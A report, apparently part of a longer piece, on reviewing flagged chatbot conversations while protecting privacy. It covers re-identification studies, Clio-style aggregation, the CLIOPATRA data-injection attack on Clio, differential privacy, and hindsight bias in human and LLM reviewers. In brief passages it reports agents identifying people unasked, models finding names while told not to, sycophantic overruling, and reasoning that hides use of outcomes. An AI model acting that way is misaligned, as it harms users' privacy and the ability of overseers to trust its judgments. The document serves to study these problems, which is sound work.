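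In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how easily somebody who knows three facts about a person could find that person's record in a cleaned collection. They used patient descriptions from American medical exam questions and real ChatGPT conversations from a public dataset. Before cleaning, their software found the right record for 92% of the patients and 97% of the conversations. After an Azure tool had removed personal identifiers, it still found 79% and 82%. The tool also did little to hide the information in the patient descriptions. By the researchers' measure, 74% was still available after cleaning, compared with 85% before.

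Because the patients in exam questions are fictional and the researchers took the three facts from the records themselves, the study doesn't show that a stranger could name anyone. It represents the situation of a neighbour, colleague or former partner who already knows a few things about the person and could learn the rest from the conversation.

Wen and Li found that models could identify interviewees from ordinary phrasing, such as a description of a role combined with a project and a period of time, even after names were masked. In their sample of 143 interviews, masking names and similar terms with Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters and reduced the models' average success at identifying people from 75% to 62%. At least one model still identified 85% of the people. When Wen and Li instead removed the passages that earlier identification attempts had shown to be revealing, average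 success fell to 35%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

A company's own software could also identify people by accident. In one set of tests in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an AI agent identified the person in 16 of 20 cases, although its task sounded harmless and nobody had asked for a name. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, the models often withheld the name, but in 37% of those cases they had already found it while searching. A team that gives a flagged conversation to an AI agent to summarize should probably turn off the agent's web access first.

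### What flagged conversations add

None of these experiments used flagged conversations, which differ from interviews and forum posts in ways that mostly make the problem worse.

Conversations can be part of very long histories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 people, or about 160 each. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from donated ChatGPT histories. It most often concerned work and education, habits, or state of mind, and people rarely stated their age or sex. The first half of a typical history contained only 52% of the disclosures, so cutting a history in half would remove about half of its personal information.

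The more small details such a history contains, the easier it is to link to a person. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match two sets of posts that the same person had written about films. At 90% precision, they could match 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Deleting what people say about themselves also leaves clues to who they are. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users described their own age, sex, religion or family role, and a model still classified 95% of the Indian users as Indian and 89% of the men as men. It misclassified half of the women as men, largely because it associated technical questions with men. Country and sex don't identify anyone by themselves, but each one reduces the number of people the user could be.

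Many flagged conversations also involve someone in distress. Li told Northeastern University that people reveal themselves gradually and may not realise how much they have shared. Anthropic's interviewees at least had a warning, while the man in the harbour town was writing at night because he couldn't sleep. Distressed people are probably easier to identify, though this is an open question, because they tend to write about what upset them, which is often a rare event. Being identified could also harm them more. Li worried that scientists might face awkward questions about relying on AI, whereas the man could lose his next job or get a visit from his manager's brother.

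The text can also identify other people, such as the manager, whose workplace, home and dispute with an employee all appear in it. Safe Harbor covers the identifiers of a patient's relatives, employers and household members, but not those of former partners, neighbours or colleagues, whom somebody with a grievance is likely to write about. Identifying any one of them usually identifies the user too, so disguising the man's details but not the manager's protects neither of them.

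News coverage can identify someone even after the identifying details have been removed. HHS gives the example of a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once. The press had reported the birth, so removing the listed identifiers would not have been enough. Similarly, if the man broke into the clinic and was arrested, the local paper would print the date, the place and probably his name, and anyone who read the conversation could match it to the news report. Teams tend to pick such cases first, so the conversations they most want to discuss are often the hardest to disguise.

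### What the investigator loses

A team could make the harbour-town conversation very hard to recognise by reducing it to "a user who had lost a job later asked about security at a workplace", but nobody could learn much from that summary. The investigator needs to know about the nine-day gap between the parked car and the question about cameras, because that is where the detector failed. The investigator also needs the exact wording of the user's last message, because the model responded to it as if it were an ordinary question.

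The team can change or remove some details without losing much useful information. It can replace calendar dates with "day 12" and "day 21", which preserves the gap, and remove the harbour, which the investigator doesn't need. The clinic is harder to disguise. Changing it to "an office" in the man's messages isn't enough, because the model's reply mentions the room where drugs are kept. Editing the reply as well would hide the possibility that he wanted to steal drugs and had no plan to hurt anyone. A dental surgery might be a better substitute, since it could plausibly have both a staff car park and a drugs cupboard. Even then, the model might have answered the altered conversation differently.

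Medicine has the same problem. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that faulty de-identification can change clinically relevant facts. Xin and colleagues tested the strongest protection available, generating new patient descriptions under *differential privacy*, a method that adds random noise to limit how much any single record can affect the result. It protected privacy well, but one generated description contradicted itself, saying that the patient was in good health with no abnormalities on examination and also had tenderness throughout the back and limbs. A model answered 42% of the exam questions correctly with these descriptions and 44% with no description.

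An investigator therefore usually has to work with text that still identifies somebody. It is sensible to keep the details the investigation depends on and make the rest less specific. The remaining protection has to come from limiting who can read the text and how much of it the company keeps, as *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) concludes about conversation logs in general.

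## Controlling who reads the text, and what is kept or released

The first protection is to copy less out of the company's main logs, because the review team could lose or misuse anything it copies, or have to hand it to a court. In the harbour-town case, the team doesn't need the man's chats about recipes, and it probably needs only an outline of his letter of complaint.

Nobody knows at the start which messages matter. If the team copied only the flagged message and the ten before it, it might miss the night in the parked car and conclude that the detector had caught the first sign of trouble. But logging user data raises privacy concerns, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so copying everything isn't a good solution either. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the whole history in a store that the team can't browse. An investigator who needs more than the first extract asks for it and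 records why. Each request may add a day to the review. This protects the man from curious staff much better than from a hacker, since the full history still exists.

The team then replaces the user's name, email address and account number with a case number. Someone who doesn't read the conversations keeps the list that links case numbers to users. Reviewers can no longer look up the user's payment details or other chats, and a stolen copy of the conversation does less damage.

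Case numbers can also hide repetition. Twenty conversations about workplace cameras may come from twenty people or from one persistent person, and the team would respond differently to each. The team can give each user one number throughout a review and a new number in the next, so that nobody can build a user's history across reviews.

### Asking questions before cutting the link

Once the company destroys the list, nobody can ask the people involved follow-up questions. Aviation has a good solution. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent accounts of their own mistakes and close calls to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). They put their name and telephone number on a detachable strip of the form. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and can phone the reporter if something is unclear.

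NASA then returns the strip to the reporter, who keeps it as proof of having reported, which can matter if the regulator later considers a penalty. Staff remove the names of people and companies, make dates and times less precise, and destroy the original. The public database typically gives the month of an event and a six-hour block of the day. Researchers who later want to know more, such as whether the crew were tired, have to rely on what the analyst asked at the time.

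ASRS makes an exception for reports about crimes and accidents, which it passes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. An AI company needs a similar exception so that a reviewer who finds a live threat in a conversation can return it to the case team while the company still knows whose account it is.

Unlike the ASRS reporter, the man in the harbour town did not volunteer. A friendly call from the company that banned him, asking what he had meant about the cameras, would be strange for him and perhaps dangerous for his manager. The team would do better to call back users who sent in complaints themselves and the employee who decided the case. That employee can explain how much of the three weeks was on the screen, but may not remember after a few hundred more cases, so the team should ask early.

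American rules for patient safety reports also treat patients differently from the clinicians and reporters involved. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports to specialist organisations that study them in confidence. Unlike users of the ASRS database, these organisations may work with identifiable reports. Stricter rules apply when they want to share a report more widely as "nonidentifiable". Information about the patient must then meet the HIPAA standard for de-identification. For the clinician and the person who reported the event, either a statistician can judge the risk of identification to be very small, or the organisation can remove a separate list of identifiers. That list lets the town and postcode stay, whereas HIPAA's Safe Harbor removes places smaller than a state. This gives staff rather weak protection, since naming a town with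 only one surgeon could identify that surgeon.

A flagged conversation needs the same checks done separately for the user, the people the user wrote about, and the employee who handled the case. A team that disguises the man can easily forget that "the night-shift reviewer in the Dublin office" may describe only one person.

### Who sees what

Most people in a learning review can do their work without reading the conversation. The table gives one way to divide the harbour-town material.

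| Role | What they see | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Person choosing cases | Category, detector scores, one-line summary | The user's words |
| Most reviewers and engineers | Structured summary, with the model's faulty reply quoted exactly | The rest of the conversation |
| Two or three investigators | The extracted text, under a case number | The account |
| Keeper of the list | Case number and account | The text and the findings |

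The structured summary might record that on day 12 the user described waiting at night outside another person's home, and that the detector scored this message close to zero. On day 21 he asked about cameras, the model told him where they are usually placed, and the detector flagged the question. An engineer could start working on the detector with that information.

But the engineer can notice only what the summary's writer includes. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues checked 200 summaries by Anthropic's Claude, each of a single conversation, and judged 96% accurate. Half of the conversations had been flagged as potentially harmful. The main failures came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude sometimes left out some of the user's requests. The harbour-town conversation is also long and covers several topics. An investigator who has the full text should therefore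 check a sample of summaries against it, and any reviewer should be able to request a particular passage.

The company also needs to log who opens each conversation and have someone read the log. If an investigator opens 40 conversations for a review that covers 12, a manager can ask why. Logging costs very little, but it can only discourage snooping, not undo it. OpenAI says the people who review flagged conversations have limited access, use secure systems and have confidentiality duties, but it doesn't describe separate levels of access for later study.

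Restricting who can read conversations can make faults harder to diagnose, as Anthropic acknowledged in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Three overlapping bugs had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Users complained, but Anthropic's internal privacy controls limited when engineers could look at conversations, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the faulty exchanges they needed to find or reproduce the bugs.

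It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the privacy controls, because Anthropic also blamed its own tests, which had missed the decline, and the confusing mix of symptoms across different kinds of hardware. It promised better tools for investigating user feedback while protecting privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers. Feedback is useful here because the user has chosen to send the conversation. When a fault is spreading, a company could also ask users whether an engineer may read their chats to fix it. Those who agree won't be a random sample, but ten good examples are often enough for an engineer looking for a bug.

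Permission is much less useful in misuse cases, since people planning harm are unlikely to give it. For those cases the company needs emergency access to the raw text that requires a second person's approval and expires automatically. The company should test this process in advance, because engineers under pressure will otherwise bypass the controls.

### Deletion dates and the courts

A team should set a deletion date when it copies the text, because people are likely to forget the copy by the end of the review. The date could be 90 days after the company has checked that its fix works. Until then, the investigators may need the original wording to run the model again. Afterwards, the team can keep its findings and an artificial test conversation that triggers the same mistake.

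Company retention periods are much longer. Anthropic's 2025 consumer policy allows it to keep flagged text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The scores alone reveal far less about a person and let the company count flags over time, but they are almost useless for finding out what went wrong. A learning review that starts in the third year is therefore probably too late, because the text will have been deleted.

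A court can override any of these dates. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a New York judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs, to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated this down to 20 million, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian account of the dispute (Sizov, 2026). OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample, de-identified, and District Judge Sidney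 Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges thought that the smaller sample, the de-identification and a court order restricting who could read the logs protected users enough.

According to Sizov, OpenAI delivered the de-identified sample in December 2025 with so many redactions that the court allegedly called it unusable. The publishers also say that OpenAI already had about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it had used internally to estimate the amount of infringement. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they asked the judge to punish OpenAI, which they accuse of deleting logs and hiding its search tools. On 2 November the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide some or all of it without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

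People running a learning review should assume that a court may ask for their files. A short retention period protects users only if the company follows it routinely before any dispute arises. Once a company expects a lawsuit over an incident, it generally has to stop deleting anything relevant, and serious incidents are most likely to lead to lawsuits. In those cases, the team may have to keep the text for years and block its own staff from reading it.

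### When the user has opted out of training

Since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have let people opt out of model training, except for conversations flagged for safety review. The company may still use these to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance its safety research. The opt-out also doesn't cover conversations that users submit as feedback.

The exception for flagged conversations is older than the opt-out. Under Anthropic's earlier privacy policy, the company trained on ordinary chats only if users opted in, but it could already use flagged chats to train models for its Trust and Safety team. So the man in the harbour town could have refused on his first day to let Anthropic train on his chats, and the company could still have used his question about cameras to train a classifier.

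According to OpenAI's consumer help pages, authorised staff and contractors may read a conversation for reasons including investigating abuse, handling legal matters and improving the models. Opting out removes only the last of these. A learning review could count as either investigating abuse or improving the models. Studying how the man got an answer about cameras looks like the first, while using his conversation to train a better answer looks like the second. OpenAI should say whether opting out prevents such a review.

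There are good reasons for some exception to the opt-out. If opting out removed a conversation from safety work, people planning harm would opt out, and the company would learn mostly from the careless ones. However, a classifier can flag an innocent conversation, and a novelist who opted out then loses that protection because of the company's mistake. The company could fix this by restoring the opt-out whenever a reviewer dismisses the flag. It should also write its terms so that an upset person could understand them.

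### How Clio summarises conversations without showing them

A company can learn a lot about groups of conversations without letting anyone read them. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is the best documented system for doing this.

A small model first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. The answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out names and other private details. For the harbour-town case, it might write, "The user asked where a workplace usually has security cameras." Software then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.

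The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description. Another model then rates each description for privacy, from 1 if somebody could identify an individual to 5 if nobody could. The system removes descriptions that score 1 or 2, and analysts see only the remaining descriptions and counts. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

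A reader can sometimes recover a small group that was dropped from a table by subtracting the other groups from the total. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% of users had low frustration and 29% had medium. The one remaining user must have had high frustration, even if the table omits that row.

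These aggregates can help a learning review. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for groups where its scores disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

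Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't identify an isolated case of extreme misuse, since it looks for patterns across many conversations. It was also less accurate on harmful material. In tests on artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% of the ordinary ones and 84% of the harmful ones in the right broad category, though the researchers suspected that the harmful test data was also of lower quality.

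Mistakes in an analysis are hard to notice when nobody can read the original conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote questions for Clio and received only aggregate results. Some questions worked well on public chat data but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic warned the researchers that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem in every one. A review team that asks this question should always allow "nothing" as an answer.

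Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic's safety runs skip two of these protections, the minimum group sizes and the final audit, so that staff can find and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link the results to individual accounts, and that only a small number of staff may see them. The main protection for flagged conversations is therefore the limit on who may see them. A company could use the safety version for case decisions and give its learning reviewers results produced with all the protections, at least until they need a particular conversation.

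### How well the aggregates protect people

In Anthropic's own test of the stricter version, on a sample of 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw texts, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor was itself a prompted model, so these figures depend on how well it recognises private information. It was right on about 98% of 1,237 test examples, in which the researchers had planted made-up private details such as names and addresses.

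Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio against a deliberate attack. They added 100 artificial medical conversations to real public chats. The attacker knew a person's age, sex and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and tried to learn the person's disease from the published descriptions. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker got the disease right for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% from guessing without the descriptions.

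The attack became less effective as the collection grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when certain, it recovered the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. All of these answers were correct. The earlier example of a month's flags had 10,899 conversations, so the rate for a review of flagged material would be nearer 8% than 2%.

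Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's final audit on 163 group descriptions that had revealed a disease, across four families of models. The auditor rejected none of them and gave more than half of them a perfect score, often on the grounds that they contained no names. This is the same mistake as removing direct identifiers and assuming that the rest is safe.

Anthropic thinks such an attack is possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would have to add conversations without knowing when to do it or what the researchers were asking. Those conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a huge amount of traffic. For its pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone from the published descriptions. They identified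 nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't test this kind of attacker, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know when a study was due to run. The Imperial test is good evidence that a stranger reading the published groups will learn little about anyone, but it can't rule out that a determined attacker with inside knowledge could learn more. Summaries of flagged conversations cover more sensitive subjects and draw on a smaller collection, so a company that publishes them should use larger minimum groups and have a person read every description before release. Anthropic's staff did this kind of review in the pilot, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study for privacy, safety or quality.

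### A mathematical guarantee, and its price

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model noticing private details. It promises that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one conversation had been missing. A reader therefore can't learn much about that conversation from the result. Formally, a method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E:

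Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) makes the promise stronger, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a report would have a 1% chance of mentioning someone waiting outside a manager's house if the harbour-town conversation were left out. With ε = 1, including the conversation could raise this to at most about 2.7%, plus δ. With ε = 5, the limit is 148%, which has no effect here but would still restrict results that were extremely unlikely to begin with.

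*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Clio with this guarantee. The system adds random noise when it forms the groups and again when it counts the conversations in each group, and it drops groups whose noisy count is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of around 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each group's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

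This privacy protection loses a lot of information. With the weakest privacy setting, for which the separate values of ε add up to about 17, the descriptions covered 72% of the topics that an ordinary Clio-like system found. With the strongest, which adds up to about 5, they covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the private system filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An investigator using this system would probably never find a new kind of harm.

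Liu and colleagues tested whether a simple detector could tell from the descriptions whether a collection included one sensitive medical conversation. It scored 0.53 with differential privacy and 0.58 without, where 0.5 is guessing. The difference is small, but the attack was also weak. Annamalai and colleagues tried their stronger attack on the private system with ε = 25, a value so large that the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. Even so, the attacker's confident answers were right only 48% of the time with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise had sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description.

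Urania's guarantee also covers single conversations, not everything one person has written. If the man's three weeks of messages were spread over 20 conversations, the guarantee for all of them together would be about 20 times weaker, for example ε = 20 instead of ε = 1. Differential privacy therefore suits published statistics, such as how many flags involved workplace disputes in each quarter. It can't help with the close study of one incident, because it ensures that any one conversation has almost no effect on the results.

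### Publishing a case that never happened

A new reviewer can't learn from statistics what a worrying conversation looks like. For training and public reports, a team can combine several real conversations into a composite case and change any details the lesson doesn't depend on. The harbour-town case could become one about a dismissed warehouse supervisor who mentions standing outside a colleague's flat and a week later asks about alarms. The team would keep the long gap and the innocent-sounding last question because they explain why the detector was late.

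Combining cases doesn't hide a detail that is rare in itself. If one of the real users trained falcons for an airport, the team has to remove that detail, however many other cases it mixes in. The writer should start from a list of what the lesson needs and invent the rest, because lightly editing a real transcript tends to leave in identifying details that nobody noticed.

Before publication, someone who didn't work on the case should try to identify the people in it, using the web, local news and a capable AI model. Anthropic bases its privacy tests on a similar figure from British data protection guidance, the "motivated intruder", who is competent and will use any public source. It also sets no fixed minimum for how many people a description must fit. Narrowing a description to twenty people who like swimming is less serious than narrowing it to twenty who want to end a relationship.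 If the case involves a threat against a former manager in a small town, even a few hundred candidates might be too few.

A composite is weaker evidence than a real conversation because outsiders can't check it, and a company could make its model look better when writing it. The company should label the case as a composite and keep a private record of the conversations it drew on until their deletion dates. It should also run the composite through the model version that failed. If the model now declines to discuss the alarms, the rewriting has removed whatever caused the mistake, and the team needs to write another version.

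## How knowing the outcome distorts a reviewer's judgment

The investigators who read the full harbour-town conversation will usually know how it ended. If the man broke into the clinic, that is probably why the team chose the conversation. Psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment for about fifty years. More recently, computer scientists have run similar experiments on language models, which companies increasingly use to read flagged conversations.

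### What changes when readers know the ending

The classic experiments appeared in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. They then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four others also read a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

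Students who had read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average. Those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and in every one, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than those who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of the students who had read an ending called it certain, so a reviewer who thinks that things could have gone differently may still be biased.

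Knowing the ending also changed which details seemed important. Students rated the importance of British officers having learned caution after some defeats on a seven-point scale. Those told that the British won gave it 5.8, those told that the Gurkas won gave it 4.1, and those told nothing gave it 4.3. This effect may distort a learning review more than the inflated probabilities do, because a review is largely a list of things that mattered. Investigators who know about the break-in will treat the night in the parked car as the centre of the conversation, but if they thought the man had gone to bed, they might see three weeks of someone coping badly with losing his job.

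In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, which was not significantly better than when students made no effort to ignore the ending. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of others who had not read an ending. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. A manager makes a similar judgment when deciding whether an employee should have seen an attack coming.

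These were students with nothing at stake, but other studies have found the same effect. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A meta-analysis of research on hindsight bias* and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. This means a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it. In 2021, Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and others repeated one of Fischhoff's original experiments and found the bias again.

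### The same decision with a different result

A reviewer could avoid hindsight bias and still judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They described medical decisions and gambles to participants and made clear that the participants had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Participants still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, though when asked, they mostly said the outcome shouldn't count.

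Knowing the outcome affects experts' judgment too. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The 112 practising anaesthesiologists who judged the cases were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was permanent. Every case involved some harm, so reviewing only harmful incidents doesn't remove the bias.

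The St Emlyn's article *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* describes a more recent British experiment by Banham-Hall and Stevens, with 93 clinicians. Each clinician read three cases in which a doctor had sent a patient home, and was told for each case that the patient had either recovered fully or died soon afterwards. For a patient with a swollen leg, clinicians rated the care as good if the patient lived and poor if the patient died. For a patient with a headache, they rated it as adequate if the patient lived and poor if the patient died. The outcome made no clear difference for a patient with chest pain, and nobody knows why. Senior clinicians were as biased as junior ones.

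The experiment was small and apparently took place at a single centre, but it shows two ways a review can go wrong. Banham-Hall and Stevens expect that some families will be wrongly told that a medical error killed a relative. They also worry that reviewers will miss real errors when the patient survives. An AI company that makes the second mistake will learn too little from near misses. If the man in the harbour town goes to bed, a reviewer may well decide that the model's answer about the cameras was fine.

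### Warnings, reasons and withheld outcomes

Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that the easiest remedy, warning reviewers about the bias and asking them to disregard the outcome, achieves very little. Experience doesn't seem to be a remedy either, judging by the senior clinicians.

Asking people to argue for other outcomes works better. In *Eliminating the hindsight bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them which of three diagnoses was correct. Those who also had to write down one reason for each possible diagnosis showed the bias less often. In the harbour-town case, a reviewer could write down one reason to think the man's question about cameras may have been innocent and one reason to think he may have been planning something.

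For *When debiasing backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. People found it hard to think of ten, and listing them increased hindsight bias, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely all along. A review form with ten blank lines for alternative explanations could therefore increase reviewers' bias instead of reducing it.

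Withholding the outcome is the most reliable remedy, because reviewers can't be influenced by something they don't know. But it works only if the outcome is absent from everything they read, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### What outcomes can legitimately teach

One reasonable argument against withholding outcomes is that bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, so a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Fischhoff accepts a version of this. Someone who has seen four nearly identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkas, should expect a Gurka victory a little more after hearing of a third such victory.

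The question is how much one outcome should count. Suppose reviewers are careless in 10% of the flags they dismiss. Serious harm follows 2 in every 1,000 careless dismissals and 1 in every 1,000 careful ones. After an attack, the chance that the reviewer was careless is:

(0.10 × 0.002) / (0.10 × 0.002 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 18%

The attack nearly doubles the probability that the reviewer was careless, but a manager who concluded from the attack alone that the reviewer had been careless would still be wrong about four times in five.

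Outcomes are much more informative in large numbers. If one version of the reviewers' guidance led to 200 attacks in 100,000 dismissals, and another led to 100 in the same number of similar cases, the company should prefer the second. A single outcome can also reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, such as the value of camera positions to a burglar. The company should use that knowledge to change its rules, but it would be unfair to assume that the original reviewer had it.

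An experiment with an AI judge suggests that a company can keep this information without letting it bias the judgment. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,255 attempts by AI agents to write a test that would detect a particular software bug. A judge model rated the quality of each agent's work, and the researchers compared its ratings with a hidden check of whether each test detected the bug. Only 16.6% of the tests did.

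Given one successful and one unsuccessful attempt, the judge rated the successful one higher about 73% of the time. This rose to 83% when the researchers told it the result of the test's first run on the faulty code. The judge looked much more perceptive, although it was reading the same attempts.

Yan and colleagues then made predictions from the result of that first run and the cost of the attempt, and measured how much the judge's ratings improved them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ratings made without the result added 0.050, and ratings made with it added 0.056. The judge that saw the result had mostly repeated a fact the researchers already had. A company that records the outcome separately from the rating would lose very little information, and it could tell which part of its assessment was about the work.

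Showing the judge the correct fix for the bug had no clear effect on its ratings. This is mildly encouraging for companies that want to give reviewers a reference answer, though judging a conversation is less clear-cut than judging code.

### Telling an AI reviewer to ignore the outcome

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have the same bias, though newer models don't always make the mistake people do. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models, all now old, for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them.

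In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one condition, the model estimated how likely an outcome was without knowing what had happened. In another, Jhang revealed the outcome but instructed the model to ignore it and predict from the situation alone. In the third, Jhang asked for the same prediction but left out the instruction to ignore the outcome.

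The second set of estimates was slightly lower than the first in the four set-ups where Jhang formally tested this, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings. It would have been higher if the models had behaved like Fischhoff's students. The instruction did affect the estimates, which were 3.9 points higher without it for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini at its high setting. These models may have overcorrected, although Jhang doesn't identify a cause and notes that they could have seen the public test questions during training.

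Jhang's figures don't show that a good modern model can simply ignore the outcome when asked, because they are averages, and large errors in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found such errors in a different setting. They asked two older models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Telling the models to ignore these details reduced some of the average bias towards particular groups, but it also moved individual decisions further from the ones the models made when they weren't given the details.

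With no special instruction, GPT-4.1's average distance from the uninformed answer was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. The distance rose to 4.64 when Christian and Mazor told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known them. When they put a redacted version in the same conversation and asked the model to consider only that version, the distance was still 7.25.

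Sending the redacted version to a fresh copy of the model, then showing the first model the copy's answer, did work. The first model usually accepted that answer. But in a related test about disputes between two people, the models overruled the copy in roughly 15% to 20% of cases, and more often when the copy had sided against the user. Christian and Mazor didn't test the effect of knowing an outcome, but their results suggest that, as a precaution, a company should start a new session that has never contained the outcome and use that session's answer directly.

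The same precaution probably applies to the original reviewer's decision. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies AI judges that see an earlier score before giving their own. It tested remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the earlier score's influence. If an AI reviewer can see that someone banned the man in the harbour town, its second opinion may not be independent of the first.

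### When the model already knows what happened

Some outcomes are in the model's training data, so keeping them out of the prompt isn't enough. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to forecast events using only what was known before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so the models had probably read about them, and others happened afterwards.

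If the models had followed the instruction, they should have forecast both kinds of event equally well. They did much better on the events they could have read about, and the instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. To check whether those events were simply easier to predict, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data did not cover it. The two models were about equally accurate on events that neither had seen.

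Models trained to reason at length kept more of the advantage than other models. Yet about 99% of their written reasoning did not refer to later events. So a company can't tell from such references in an AI reviewer's explanation whether the reviewer is using the outcome.

A date alone can be enough to make a model use what it knows about the outcome. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of the American economy, in versions with and without the date, and asked for predictions about the market. The date made all six models from the 2026 generation more pessimistic about months in a financial crisis, compared with calm months. It had the same effect on four of the five 2025 models and on none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it.

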